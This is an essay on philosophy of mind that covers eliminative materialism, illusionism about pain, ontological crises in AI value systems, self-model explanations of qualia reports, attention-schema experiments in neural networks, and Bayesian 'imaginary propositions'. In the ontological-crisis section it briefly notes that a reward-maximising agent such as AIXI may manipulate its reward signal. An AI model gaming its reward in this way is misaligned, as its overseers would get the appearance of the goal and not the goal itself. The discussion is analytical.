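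Kurt Baier objected that no physiological theory could show someone that he was wrong about being in pain, so pain must be something private that physiology cannot describe. Rorty answered by imagining a man who burns himself and winces. A scanner shows the process that goes with pain in everyone else, but the man sincerely denies that he feels any pain. He might be misjudging his sensation, or he might not know that "pain" covers what he feels. Rorty thought nothing could tell us which. Other people will accept the man's word about his pain only if they think he knows what "pain" means, and they check that by looking at his behaviour and perhaps his brain.

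This is a good argument against the claim that nobody could overrule a sincere report of pain. But it shows only that the man's neighbours might reasonably disbelieve him, which doesn't settle whether he has a sensation.

### Would the Antipodeans still feel pain?

Most people will want to say that a burned Antipodean is in pain, whatever he calls it. Cornman (1968), in *On the Elimination of 'Sensations' and Sensations*, turned this reaction into a more detailed objection, though he agreed that Rorty's position is consistent. People who called a narwhal's horn a unicorn's horn were referring to something real, although there are no unicorn horns. Similarly, people who talk about sensations could be referring to brain processes even if there are no sensations.

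But Cornman argued that none of the familiar cases gives us a reason to think so:

- Someone who says "that is a unicorn's horn" makes an ordinary mistake, which we could expose by finding the animal it came from.
- Someone who says "that is Zeus's thunderbolt" assumes an unseen cause of lightning, and a better theory can do without it.
- Someone who reports a pink rat may be describing a hallucination. We can't say that a reported pain was really just something in the mind, because that is where pains were supposed to be.

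A person can say "This hurts" without making either of the first two mistakes. Cornman added that if we described experience only in physical terms, we could no longer describe pains as sharp or throbbing, because no sentence about neurons means the same as those descriptions.

Rorty replied with *In defense of eliminative materialism* (1970). According to the abstract on PhilArchive, he accused his critics of tacitly accepting the Myth of the Given by assuming that people experience pains as pains before learning any particular vocabulary. He had already assumed in the 1965 paper that there is no awareness before language. If he is right, the Antipodeans' way of talking leaves out no further fact about whether they "really" feel pain.

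The argument against the Myth of the Given is not enough to support this answer. If knowledge requires concepts, a baby with a burned hand may not *know* that it is in pain, but it doesn't follow that the baby feels no pain. Rorty could say that the baby only reacts to the burn, but few people would withhold an anaesthetic for that reason.

Lycan and Pappas found a different problem. Rorty said that we believe in tables but not in demons because it would be terribly inconvenient to stop using the word "table". By his own account, the same is true of the word "sensation", so sensations should be as real as tables. If Rorty insists that there are no sensations, then our belief that people are sometimes in pain is false, but he had said that people who report sensations need not be making an empirical mistake. His position seems to become either identification or Feyerabend's more radical view.

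Rorty later gave up the project. *After Metaphysics* quotes him saying in 1979 that philosophers should abandon both the reductive and eliminative versions of the identity theory, though he still called himself a materialist. The Antipodeans show that people could get by with a very different vocabulary for what happens when they burn themselves. This is compatible with pain being the neural firing they describe, and it gives us little reason to deny that pain exists.

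### Learning to introspect the brain

Churchland, who credits Sellars, Feyerabend and Rorty, thought the new vocabulary would change what people notice. A child hears a symphony as one seamless sound. Forty years later, as its conductor, the same person hears separate chords and can name them. An expert taster finds fifteen or twenty elements in what most of us just call red wine, including tannin, glycol and various sugars, and can estimate the amount of each.

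Churchland argued that with enough neuroscience and practice, people could observe their own brains, recognising a dopamine level or the firing rate of a neural pathway without inferring it. He said this would feel exactly like ordinary introspection, because people have been introspecting brain states all along.

Part of this claim is easy to satisfy. Anyone who can feel that a room is at about 21°C can learn to multiply the absolute temperature by a constant and say that the average kinetic energy of the room's molecules is about 6 × 10⁻²¹ joules. But this doesn't let her tell more rooms apart. Similarly, the robot could change every "red here now" in its log to "0.7 volts" without detecting anything new about its circuits. It would also still need some belief about how its data relate to those circuits, called a bridge hypothesis, and Rob Bensinger has asked whether an agent could ever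 drop such hypotheses.

The conductor has learned more than new names, because she can distinguish chords that once sounded alike to her. A fair test of Churchland's claim would therefore look for new abilities. Experimenters could change a firing rate in someone's brain from 85 to 95 hertz while she looked at the same grey wall, and ask her to report the rate without seeing any instruments. If training made her reports follow the changes, she would be detecting something about her brain. Churchland reports no experiment of this kind.

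Churchland's examples also concern things outside the brain, since the conductor learns about sounds and the taster about wine. Mandik (2006) describes the conflict between Churchland's claim and the transparency of experience. If introspection reveals only what an experience represents, such as a blue square on the wall, it reveals nothing about neurons. A defender of Churchland could reply that training might give people new introspective states that track neurons, as vision tracks the colours of surfaces. On a tracking theory, those states would represent neurons.

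Churchland proposed a test for Mary too. Suppose that seeing red is a firing rate of 90 hertz in some network, and that Mary has learned to describe all her black, white and grey experiences in such terms. Experimenters then show her something red for the first time. Churchland thought she might be able to tell, by introspection alone, that this is the 90-hertz state that tomatoes cause, and that she might do the same for other new colours. Some musicians can imagine an unusual chord from its name, even if they have never heard it, and then recognise it when someone plays it among three or four chords.

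But those musicians have heard the individual notes. Churchland suggested that a colour sensation may also be like a chord, with three parts that depend on how well a surface reflects light at three wavelengths. White paper reflects all three well, black paper reflects all three poorly, and grey paper is in between. So Mary has only experienced the three parts at equal strength, like someone who has heard three notes only when they were played together and equally loudly. She might be able to imagine an unequal mixture, but the musicians' success does not show that she could.

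If Mary passed, it would be harder to maintain that she could not have known what red is like. Her success would be weaker evidence that her experience *is* a firing rate. In *Churchland on Reduction, Qualia, and Introspection*, Shoemaker grants that we might learn to make such reports, but he does not accept that this strengthens the case for reduction. A dualist could explain Mary's success by saying that a law of nature links each quale to a firing rate, so that Mary feels the quale and names the corresponding rate.

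### Carrying a goal into a new picture of the world

A change of vocabulary can also cause trouble for anyone whose goals depend on the old one. If someone wants to reduce pain but her best theory of the world no longer mentions it, it is not obvious what she should do. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, described this problem for machines. An agent's ontology is its model of what exists, and the agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal has no clear meaning in a new model. For example, a machine's goal might be to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the machine then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it no longer has a clear target. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives the human example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild her goals.

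An agent could avoid the problem by caring only about its own inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. AIXI, an idealised agent designed by Marcus Hutter, does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory, because we want machines to change the world, and such an agent may try to manipulate the signal instead.

His own method translates the goal. Let O₀ be the old model, O₁ the new one, and U a function that gives each state in O₀ a number for how good it is. We need a translation φ that says, for each new state *s*, how probable it is that *s* corresponds to each old state *t*. The value of the new state is then the average value of the old states it might correspond to:

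U₁(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U(t), adding over all the old states t.

To find φ, de Blanc looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction. An agent should be able to translate a state into the other model, predict there what an action would do, translate the result back, and get nearly the same answer as in its own model. The two models' predictions of what the agent's sensors will detect should also match. A program measures how far a pair of translations falls short of these conditions, regardless of what the states are called, and adjusts the pair until it can't improve the score.

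De Blanc tried this on an agent that models its world as a four-square corridor and has the goal of standing at the right-hand end. It can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best translation from ten runs of the program, with values rounded. The last column applies the same translation to a different goal, which gives one more point for each step to the right in the old corridor.

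| Square in the new model | Square in the old model | Value if only the right end counts | Value if each step counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

So the agent walks to the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a limited number of states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and movements.

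The method also cannot conclude that something in the old model never existed, because it matches every new state with some old state. If Rorty's tribe used it after learning about germs, it would probably translate "the patient has pneumonia bacteria" as "the fat red demon is nearby", since the same mould gets rid of both. That works well if the tribe wants to keep the demon away. But a witch-doctor who wanted to befriend the demon would now have to befriend bacteria, because the method preserves what a thing does, which may not be why he cared about it.

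### Whether pain would still matter

The same question comes up when people ask whether illusionism makes pain unimportant. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) has a simple model of a person's values that helps state the question. The person gives a positive or negative weight to each feature of events that they care about. To evaluate a course of events, we multiply the strength of each feature by its weight and add up the results.

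Suppose Anna gives felt pain a weight of −10. If "felt pain" means a private inner quality, and illusionists are right that no such qualities exist, then the strength of felt pain is always zero and torture subtracts nothing from her total. If it instead means whatever state people are in when they burn themselves, illusionism doesn't change her total.

Galen Strawson takes the first view of what illusionists are committed to, and says that if they are right, nobody has ever suffered. Frankish compares pain with epilepsy, because Hippocrates denied that epilepsy came from the gods without denying that people had seizures. Frankish likewise picks out pain by examples, such as the state he would be in if someone punched him on the nose. He identifies pain with a complicated set of reactions, and thinks it is bad because it captures our attention and makes us afraid and desperate for relief.

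Kammerer, who is also an illusionist, doubts that our values can survive so easily. He imagines a man called Piotr who wakes every night in terrible pain. For an hour he can't move or speak, and by morning the episode has left no trace in his memory or behaviour. Zombie Piotr is in the same physical and functional state each night but has no felt qualities. Kammerer accepts that this is bad for Zombie Piotr too. But if felt qualities in themselves would make pain bad, he thinks it would be an amazing coincidence if the two men's nights were *equally* bad.

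Frankish replies that when he tries to imagine Piotr's pain, he remembers the worst pain he has ever had and adds the idea that it has an irreducible inner quality. If illusionism is true, the pain he remembers was a functional state, so he should imagine the same thing for Zombie Piotr. He also asks us to imagine Piotr's pain with everything functional removed. Piotr would then be calm and able to think pleasant thoughts. He wouldn't want relief or even be aware, in the functional sense, of being in pain. Frankish can't imagine that this would still be excruciating, and he certainly doesn't think it would be worse than having all the reactions without the quality.

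That is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the quality alone makes pain bad. It is weaker against someone who thinks pain is so bad because it has both the quality and the reactions. She can agree that the quality would be harmless by itself and still think Zombie Piotr is better off.

*Building Conscious AI* discusses another argument from Kammerer. We are sure that pain is bad largely because introspection seems to show us that it is. If introspection is wrong about what pain is, we should also be suspicious of introspective judgments about how much pain matters. Kammerer therefore considers basing moral concern on other things, such as agency and desires. Frankish replies that our belief that pain is bad can be justified because it is reliably connected with the reactions that make pain bad. But this assumes that those reactions do make pain bad, and we need some reason besides introspection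 to think so. The desire for relief is the most promising source of such a reason, since we can often see from what people and animals do that they want a pain to stop.

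## Why a system with a model of itself would report qualia

If introspection misdescribes pain, something about how brains represent themselves should explain the mistake. Chalmers calls the general version of this explanatory task the meta-problem. A few researchers have tried to specify what a robot would need in order to describe itself as people do, and some have written small programs to try out their ideas.

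### A self-model with two parts

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, tried to explain in *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965) why people get confused about mind and matter. By his definition, one thing is a model of another for a particular person if that person can use it to answer their questions about the other thing. A street map is a model of a town for someone looking for the station, but not for someone who wants to know what the houses cost.

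He wrote M for a man or a machine, M* for the model of M that M carries inside it, and M** for M's model of M*. Suppose M is the robot with the camera:

1. M* has two parts. One covers the robot's body, such as its height and reach. The other covers its goals, what it has seen and what it means to do next.
2. Someone asks the robot how tall it is, and it finds the answer in M*.
3. Someone asks what kind of thing it is. To answer, the robot has to describe M* in general terms, and for that it uses M**.
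4. M** records that M* has two parts, so the robot answers that it has a body and a mind.

The answer is sincere and roughly correct as a description of M*. The robot makes a mistake if it concludes that M itself consists of two things. Answers about how the mind and the body are connected get muddled because the two parts of M* overlap in ways too complicated for M** to describe.

Minsky doubted that a finished science of the brain would change how people think about themselves. Chemists kept their own concepts after quantum theory because the theory is too remote from most chemical problems, and he expected everyday talk about minds to survive for the same reason. So the robot could read its whole wiring diagram and still talk like a dualist. Its self-model doesn't logically have to be crude. Minsky pointed out that a Turing machine, an idealised computer, can print a complete description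 of itself and still carry out other calculations. But it can't analyse every step as it takes it, because it would never get past the first.

A model with two parts may not be enough to produce dualism, though. People describe a chess program both as electronics and as something that is trying to win, and few conclude that it has a soul. Minsky's explanation also does not cover red in particular.

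He ended by predicting that intelligent machines would be as confused and stubborn about consciousness as people are. He added that the strength of their convictions would be evidence only about their models of themselves. This second claim does not hold in general. The robot's confident statement that it is 1.2 metres tall is good evidence of its height if the figure in M* came from a measurement. Similarly, whether a conviction about consciousness is evidence of anything beyond the model depends on how it got there.

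### A program that cannot say what red is

In an account published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2017), Luke Muehlhauser describes a Python program, written by Buck Shlegeris, that gives specific answers about colour. Each colour is a number from 0 to 255. When a user types in that the program has "experienced" a colour, the program stores that number in its memory. A separate reasoning part answers questions by drawing conclusions from a list of axioms. It receives only the size of the difference between each pair of colours, never the stored numbers.

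Suppose 20 is a shade of red, and the program experiences colours 20, 21 and 120. The first row of this table shows the information available to the reasoning part.

| Numbers in memory | First and second | Second and third | First and third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 21, 120 | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| 70, 71, 170 (50 added to each) | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| 235, 234, 135 (each subtracted from 255) | 1 | 99 | 100 |

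The program can work out from these differences that the first colour is more like the second than the third. If a user asks whether the first colour is number 20, it answers that it doesn't know. Its axioms imply that the colour has some definite value, but it has no information about why it can't access that value. So its position is much like that of someone who insists that red looks a certain way but can't say what way.

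The other two rows show why the program accepts that spectra could be shifted or inverted. Adding the same amount to every value doesn't change the differences, and neither does inverting the scale. 312 different sets of three numbers would fit the differences in the table. Shlegeris and Muehlhauser imagine that the program has also learned about other agents, which rank colours as it does and can't state their values either. It then concludes that their colours might be shifted or inverted relative to its own.

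The program reaches this conclusion rather easily because its colours lie on an evenly spaced line. Human colour space is uneven, and a program with a more realistic colour space would have to rule out many of the swaps. But Locke imagined his inverted spectrum without measurements of colour similarity, so the same judgement in humans may depend on not knowing the structure of colour space in detail.

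The program also doesn't show why anyone would build a mind this way. Shlegeris hid the numbers from the reasoning part to get the result, but the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has suggested why a learner might need inner labels that it can't analyse.

### Why an illusion of experience seems impossible

The program also outputs the claim that nobody can be mistaken about their own experiences. Shlegeris got this result by implementing a mechanism that Kammerer had proposed to explain why it is unusually hard to imagine that illusionism is true. You can easily imagine that an optical illusion is misleading you, or even that you have no hands and are hallucinating the ones you see. It is much harder to imagine that you seem to be having an experience of red but are having no such experience.

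Kammerer's later paper, *The illusion of conscious experience*, traces the difficulty to a simple theory of mind that he thinks people are born with. They can't recite the theory, but it guides their judgements. According to the theory, a rose appears to you because you enter an inner state that resembles it, and an experience of a rose is whichever inner state resembles a rose most closely. If you are in that state and there is no rose, you have an illusion of a rose. The trouble starts when someone applies the theory to experience itself:

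1. To have an illusion of something is to be in the inner state that most resembles it when the thing itself is absent.
2. The inner state that most resembles an experience of red is an experience of red.
3. So to have an illusion of an experience of red, you would need to have an experience of red while having no experience of red.
4. That is a contradiction.

Anyone whose judgements follow this theory will find illusionism incoherent, even if it is true. Kammerer thinks the theory is false, because no inner state resembles a rose in the required way. Illusionists therefore need a technical sense of "illusion". In *Not Disillusioned*, Frankish suggests defining it as an inaccurate representation that the mind produces systematically and that knowledge cannot correct.

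The argument allows for ordinary mistakes about experience. Kammerer discusses a blindfolded student who hears that a razor is about to cut his throat. Someone touches his throat with an icicle instead, and for a moment he judges that he is in pain. Most people can understand this as a hasty judgement, but they resist the suggestion that everything seemed to him exactly as if he were in pain when he wasn't. So the program's answer, that nobody can be mistaken at all, goes further than the intuition Kammerer set out to explain.

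He offers only a possible explanation, with no experiments to test it. As indirect support, he notes that philosophers since Aristotle have explained perception by resemblance. This is weak evidence that the idea is innate, since Aristotle influenced most of the medieval philosophers who held it.

Muehlhauser didn't think the program was a compelling reply to people who find functionalist theories too sketchy. He had guessed that coding a proposed mechanism would teach them something interesting about it, such as that it was subtly incoherent, about one time in five, but he lowered that estimate after they had tried a few. Much of the code only served the theorem prover, and he thought hardly anyone would read an explanation of ten such mechanisms because it would be so long. Before they stopped, Shlegeris found that his logic couldn't express a belief that someone holds by default and gives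 up after hearing an argument, which is how he thinks people usually respond to the inverted spectrum.

Shlegeris chose the axioms to produce the judgements, so the program shows that these mechanisms can produce the right words, but it is not evidence that human brains use them.

### A rough model of attention

In *Illusionism Big and Small*, the neuroscientist Michael Graziano (2024) argues that the brain has a model of its own attention, which he calls the attention schema. The brain can't process everything equally, so attention strengthens some signals, which then have more influence on thought and action. The brain also keeps a rough model of the body, which helps control it. With your eyes shut, you can tell that your arm is in the air, but not which muscles are holding it there. The brain might need the attention schema for a similar reason, to help control attention.

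Suppose Ben looks at a tomato. On Graziano's theory, this is how he comes to report an experience:

1. Ben's brain strengthens its signals about the tomato.
2. His attention schema represents what is happening. It leaves out the neurons, which don't matter for controlling attention, and describes something simpler, a mind that has taken hold of a tomato.
3. This description reaches the systems that Ben reasons and speaks with.
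4. He says that he has an experience of the tomato. If someone presses him, he adds that the experience is inside him and doesn't seem to be physical.

Graziano prefers "caricature" to "illusion", because attention is real and the schema is useful even though it is inaccurate.

Graziano points out that attention and reported awareness nearly always go together. A driver who says she never saw a road sign was almost certainly not attending to it. But people can attend to something without reporting awareness of it, and the theory predicts that they will then have trouble controlling their attention. Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, review the experiments on this and treat one from 2006 as the most informative. Participants had to pick out two digits from a stream of letters while dots moved in the background. When 5% of the dots moved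 together, too few for people to tell the direction, performance dropped sharply. At 20%, people could tell the direction, and the dots no longer measurably reduced performance. So people ignored the stronger distraction more successfully, which fits Graziano's prediction. But Thorat and Chopra note that a stronger signal might cause both awareness and better control without either one causing the other.

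### Attention schemas in neural networks

Researchers have also added attention schemas to artificial networks to test whether they help. The most recent of these studies, *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025), added one to transformers, the networks behind today's chatbots. It reports that the networks were more robust to noise and to inputs designed to mislead them.

Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether a schema helps networks interpret one another. They trained small transformers to sort pictures, for example into golf balls and garbage trucks. Some of the networks also had to predict their own attention, meaning the numbers that determine how much each part of a picture influences the rest of the computation. The researchers recorded these numbers, scrambled half of the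 recordings, and trained other networks to tell the genuine recordings from the scrambled ones. The table shows how often those other networks were right, averaged over 27 runs, where guessing would give 50%.

| Network that produced the recording | Judge with a schema | Judge without a schema |
|---|---|---|
| With a schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Without a schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

When one network judged another's attention, giving the judge a schema improved its performance by about 10 percentage points if the other network had one too, and by less than 2 if it didn't. Giving the observed network a schema had a larger effect, making its attention much easier to recognise. Farrell and colleagues suggest that a network that learns to predict itself also becomes more predictable.

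To check whether the schema helped only by making the networks more complex, they took networks trained on one picture-sorting task and retrained them on another. They found no significant difference between networks with and without a schema, though the comparison had little statistical power.

The networks with a schema had extra layers that could set individual attention values to zero, and the researchers made their recordings after this step. The judges may therefore have recognised the pattern of zeros, which need not be related to self-prediction. Testing a network with these layers but no training in self-prediction would distinguish the effect of the layers from that of the training.

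In the last experiment, pairs of networks coloured in a picture. On each turn, each network chose pixels without seeing the other's choice. The pair earned a joint reward for new pixels and lost some of it when their choices overlapped. The average reward was 2.04 when both networks had a schema, 1.91 when one did and 1.76 when neither did. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema was the one that learned to colour more and more pixels, presumably because its partner had become easier to predict.

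Earlier studies used simpler forms of attention or gave less detailed results:

- Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, found that simple networks developed a schema by themselves when attention was both important to the task and hard to keep track of.
- Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, compared several ways of adding a schema to agents that had to coordinate. In their preliminary results, agents did best when the schema was a recurrent network that controlled attention.
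- Wilterson and Graziano (2021) trained an agent to move a spotlight of attention in order to catch a moving object. It learned the task with a schema and did much worse when they switched the schema off. An agent that never had one learned poorly, although in theory it had enough information.

So a model of attention can be useful, at least to small networks. But Graziano's theory also requires that the same model makes people say they are conscious, and these tasks involve catching, colouring and sorting, not talking about experience. Thorat and Chopra say that this second step needs its own evidence. They add that the theory doesn't yet explain why a burn hurts or why experience seems irreducible to anything physical, and note that Chalmers and Kammerer have made similar criticisms. An incomplete description is not enough to make something seem non-physical. A map of the London Underground,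 for example, leaves out nearly everything about the trains without making them seem non-physical.

Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues, in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness* (2026), propose an experiment that would address the gap. Researchers would look inside a large AI model for a variable that tracks the model's own attention, then alter that variable. If the model's priorities and its reports about itself both changed as predicted, that would be evidence that the reports depend on the self-model. Normandale and colleagues don't claim that modelling one's own attention is enough for felt experience.

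### Does explaining the report leave anything over?

Graziano thinks that if a theory of this kind fully explained why Ben says he is conscious, no separate feeling would remain to explain. If neurons produced a feeling, he argues, the feeling would have to act back on neurons in exactly the right pattern for Ben to know about it and describe it. Ben's brain would need cells that respond to feelings as the cells in his retina respond to light. Graziano calls this effect of feelings on neurons Arrow B and complains that most theories ignore it.

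Even if Ben is conscious, that alone doesn't explain why he says he is, because a brain can contain things its owner can't report. Graziano gives the example of blood, which flows through Ben's brain in a complicated pattern. Ben can't report that pattern because nothing in his brain turns it into information he can use.

That is a good reason to demand a mechanism, and a dualist who thinks qualia affect what people say will have trouble providing one. Physicalist realists can reply, as they do to the debunking argument, that the feeling is itself the neural activity behind the report. They could accept Graziano's entire theory and conclude that consciousness is attention, or some process close to it, and that people describe it badly.

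Graziano's explanation of how someone comes to say that there is an apple in front of him starts with light bouncing off a real apple. To reach his conclusion about feelings, Graziano needs to add that nothing in the full explanation of Ben's report could *be* the feeling. A physicalist realist will deny that. Chalmers might accept it and conclude that the explanation has left the feeling out.

Shlegeris's program is a useful test case because anyone can inspect its code, which accounts for every word of its output. The program judges that the first colour has a definite value that it can't state, which is true because the number 20 is stored in its memory. It also judges that it can't be mistaken about what it has experienced. That is false, because a fault could change the 20 to 90, and the program would then make mistakes about the first colour while still reporting that such mistakes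 are impossible. The code fully explains both judgements, but finding out whether either one is true requires comparing that judgement with what is in the machine.

The 20 in memory is not a quale in the thick sense. For example, it isn't private, since Shlegeris can print it out. It may not matter which number it is, either. On his website, Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik presents a simpler program of this kind and considers swapping its codes for green and blue. If someone swapped them everywhere, the program would use the same words and make the same associations as before. Tomasik concludes that a colour experience consists in what a system does with a colour, and that the code is arbitrary. A believer in intrinsic qualia would disagree, but we could not tell from Ben's reports who was right, because he would say the same things after such a swap.

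## Why a Bayesian learner needs propositions about how things seem

Shlegeris deliberately built a program that can't say what its colours are. Schwarz (2018), in *Imaginary Foundations*, argues that a designer could build something similar unintentionally, just by working out how a robot should learn from its sensors. The robot would need inner labels that it is certain about and can't analyse, and it might describe them much as people describe qualia.

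### Two rules for changing beliefs

Bayesians treat beliefs as probabilities between 0 and 1. The probability of A given E, written P(A | E), is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of E. According to Bayes's rule, when an agent learns E and nothing else, its new probability for any claim A should be its old probability for A given E:

Pnew(A) = Pold(A | E) = Pold(A and E) / Pold(E)

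When a Bayesian agent updates on evidence E, its new probability for E is 1, so it becomes certain of E. If a robot points its camera at a wall and its sensor enters some state s, E can't be "the wall is red", because a white wall in red light could produce the same state. Schwarz gives the example of seeing what looks like rain through a window. The scene could be a film set, or the liquid could be vodka, and looking out would not rule out vodka if you had taken that possibility seriously beforehand.

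In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule that doesn't require certainty. Someone who glimpses a tablecloth in poor light might become 60% confident that it is green and 40% confident that it is blue. If E has a new probability of x, Jeffrey's rule adjusts every other belief as follows:

Pnew(A) = x × Pold(A | E) + (1 − x) × Pold(A | not E)

Suppose Anna thinks the probability that the cloth is her aunt's is 0.5 if it is green and 0.1 if it is blue. After her glimpse, she gives green a probability of 0.6 and blue 0.4, so her probability that the cloth is her aunt's is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34.

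The rule doesn't specify where Anna's 0.6 should come from. Rudolf Carnap raised this difficulty, now known as the input problem, in letters to Jeffrey in 1957. He had considered a similar rule and given it up because he couldn't find an answer. Jeffrey never gave one, and Schwarz thinks nobody else has found a plausible one.

### A red wall or a red lamp

Suppose the robot believes that the wall is red with probability 0.5 and, independently, that the lamp is red with probability 0.2. Its sensor enters state s with probability 0.9 if either is red, and with probability 0.1 if neither is. After s, its confidence that the wall is red should depend on what it already believed about the lamp.

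| What the robot knows about the lamp | Probability of s if the wall is red | Probability of s if the wall is not red | Probability that the wall is red, after s |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is white | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Only that it is red with probability 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| It is red | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The 0.26 is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1. Since the wall was equally likely to be red or not, each figure in the last column is the figure in the second column divided by the sum of the figures in the second and third.

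So a designer can't give the robot one fixed x to use whenever s occurs. Even when 0.78 is the right probability for a red wall, applying Jeffrey's rule to "the wall is red" gives the wrong probability for a red lamp. The robot treats the colors of the wall and the lamp as independent, so the rule leaves the probability of a red lamp at 0.2. It should rise to 0.31, because a red lamp is one possible cause of s.

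The designer could apply the rule to "at least one of them is red" instead. That gives the right answers for both wall and lamp, but only if x is 0.9, 0.93 or 1, depending on the row of the table. In every row, though, s is nine times as likely if at least one of them is red as if neither is, so perhaps the robot could store that ratio and multiply its odds by nine whenever s occurs.

This goes wrong when the robot looks twice. Suppose it knows that the lamp is white, and that anything that misled its sensor the first time would mislead it again. The first look raises its probability for the claim about the wall from 0.5 to 0.9. Multiplying the odds by nine again would raise it to about 0.99, although the second look adds no information. Daniel Garber raised a similar objection in 1980 to a solution Hartry Field had suggested. To work out how much a second look should change its beliefs,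 the robot has to keep track of which state its sensor was in, and its beliefs about the wall and the lamp don't record that.

The robot should respond to s in light of its earlier beliefs, not to whatever really caused s. Schwarz (2019), in *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts*, describes an animal that leaves a snake-like stick in the grass and later comes back to check that it is still there. Someone has taken the stick, and a snake has crawled into its place. The animal should conclude that it is looking at the stick, even though a snake caused what it sees, because it has only the stimulus and its earlier beliefs to go on.

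### An extra proposition for the sensor state

Schwarz solves the problem by adding a proposition, called I, and connecting it to the sensor so that s makes the robot certain of I. Before looking, the robot has a probability for every combination of wall, lamp and I.

| Wall | Lamp | I is true | I is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | White | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Red | Red | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Not red | Red | 0.09 | 0.01 |
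| Not red | White | 0.04 | 0.36 |

When s occurs, the robot crosses out the last column and divides the numbers in the "true" column by their total, 0.58. The wall is then red with probability 0.45 / 0.58, or 0.78, and the lamp is red with probability 0.31. If the robot knows that the lamp is white, only the first and last rows count, and the probability that the wall is red is 0.36 / 0.40, or 0.9. If it knows that the lamp is red, only the middle rows count, and that probability is 0.5.

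The robot has used Bayes's rule throughout, but someone who could see only its beliefs about the wall and the lamp would think it was following Jeffrey's rule, with the right x each time. It can also handle the second look, because if it expects the proposition I to be true again a moment later, finding that I is true again hardly changes its beliefs.

Schwarz calls I an imaginary proposition, and calls propositions about things like walls and lamps real, by analogy with the two parts of a complex number. An imaginary proposition doesn't have to describe the sensor. A robot that looks for mushrooms doesn't need information about electrochemistry, so its imaginary propositions can be bare tags such as "A". If engineers gave it a camera that worked at different voltages, they could connect the new sensor states to the old tags without changing its database. The probabilities that link the tags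 to the world act as bridge hypotheses.

Schwarz acknowledges that robots have long learned from sensors in roughly this way, but he is more interested in what such a system would believe about its own inputs. In his 2019 paper, the tags belong to the results of earlier processing, which has already picked out edges, shapes and colours. He doesn't think the brain has a tag for every pattern of light, because an eye with a million receptors, each able to distinguish ten kinds of light, could be in 10^1,000,000 different states.

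### Why a tag would seem like a quale

If the robot learns to talk and starts to theorise about its own perception, but its reasoning doesn't separate imaginary propositions from real ones, it will treat the proposition I as an odd fact about the world.

After s, the robot is certain of I but not of anything about the wall or the lamp, so it might say that it could be wrong about the wall but not about *this*. Schwarz thinks people are in a similar position. If you are reading at a desk, you can rule out that you are on an ordinary skiing trip, with the wind in your face and no hallucinations. David Lewis saw this as a problem for physicalists. If experiences are brain states, you seem to be ruling out other brain states just by being in one, but, as he put it, "Making discoveries in neurophysiology is not so easy!" Lewis concluded that physicalists must deny that we can rule such situations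 out. Schwarz says we can, without learning anything about neurons, because skiing comes with an imaginary proposition that is incompatible with the one you are now certain of.

The proposition I also doesn't follow from any physical fact. Every row of the table has a positive number in both columns, so full knowledge of the wall and the lamp wouldn't settle whether I is true. Telling the robot about the voltage behind its camera needn't help either, because nothing about a bare tag indicates which voltage goes with it. Similarly, Mary could know which brain state red things cause without knowing which imaginary proposition that state will make her certain of. Zombies are conceivable because the complete physical truth is logically compatible with both I and its denial. The robot could learn from experience that 0.7 volts and I always go together. It would then consider that voltage without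 I conceivable but very unlikely, which is how a dualist who believes in laws connecting brains and qualia views zombies.

The robot would probably also think of these facts as private, because only its own sensors make it certain of I. If it assumes that other robots are like itself, it will suppose that they have private facts of their own. It could then wonder whether their red is like its own and find no measurement that would settle the question.

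Schwarz also explains an opposing intuition. We can imagine everyone's experience running two hours late, so that people feel asleep while they are eating breakfast, but this seems absurd. If the physical facts don't settle what we experience, it is a remarkable coincidence that our experiences fit what we are doing. Schwarz argues that we can conceive of the mismatch because the imaginary propositions are logically compatible with any situation. It seems absurd because perception couldn't teach us anything unless each of these propositions counted from the start as strong evidence for a narrow range of situations. Few explanations of the meta-problem account for both intuitions.

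### Whether there are phenomenal facts

Schwarz concludes that phenomenal properties are an illusion, but not that nobody feels pain. He imagines a purely physical community whose members are disposed to say a sentence, Q, whenever burning their fingers makes them certain of a particular imaginary proposition. He thinks "I am feeling pain" works roughly like Q. Someone who says Q with burnt fingers is using the language correctly, so we can call what he says true. But in a strict sense, a sentence is true only if it represents the world as it is. Q doesn't represent the world at all, so in that sense it is neither true nor false.

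In his blog post *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts* (2019), Schwarz compares this with non-cognitivism in ethics, which holds that a sentence such as "stealing is wrong" expresses an attitude and doesn't describe a fact. He adds that an agent would break its system for learning if it gave every imaginary proposition a probability of zero, so it should keep believing such propositions even if it knows that nothing in the world makes them true.

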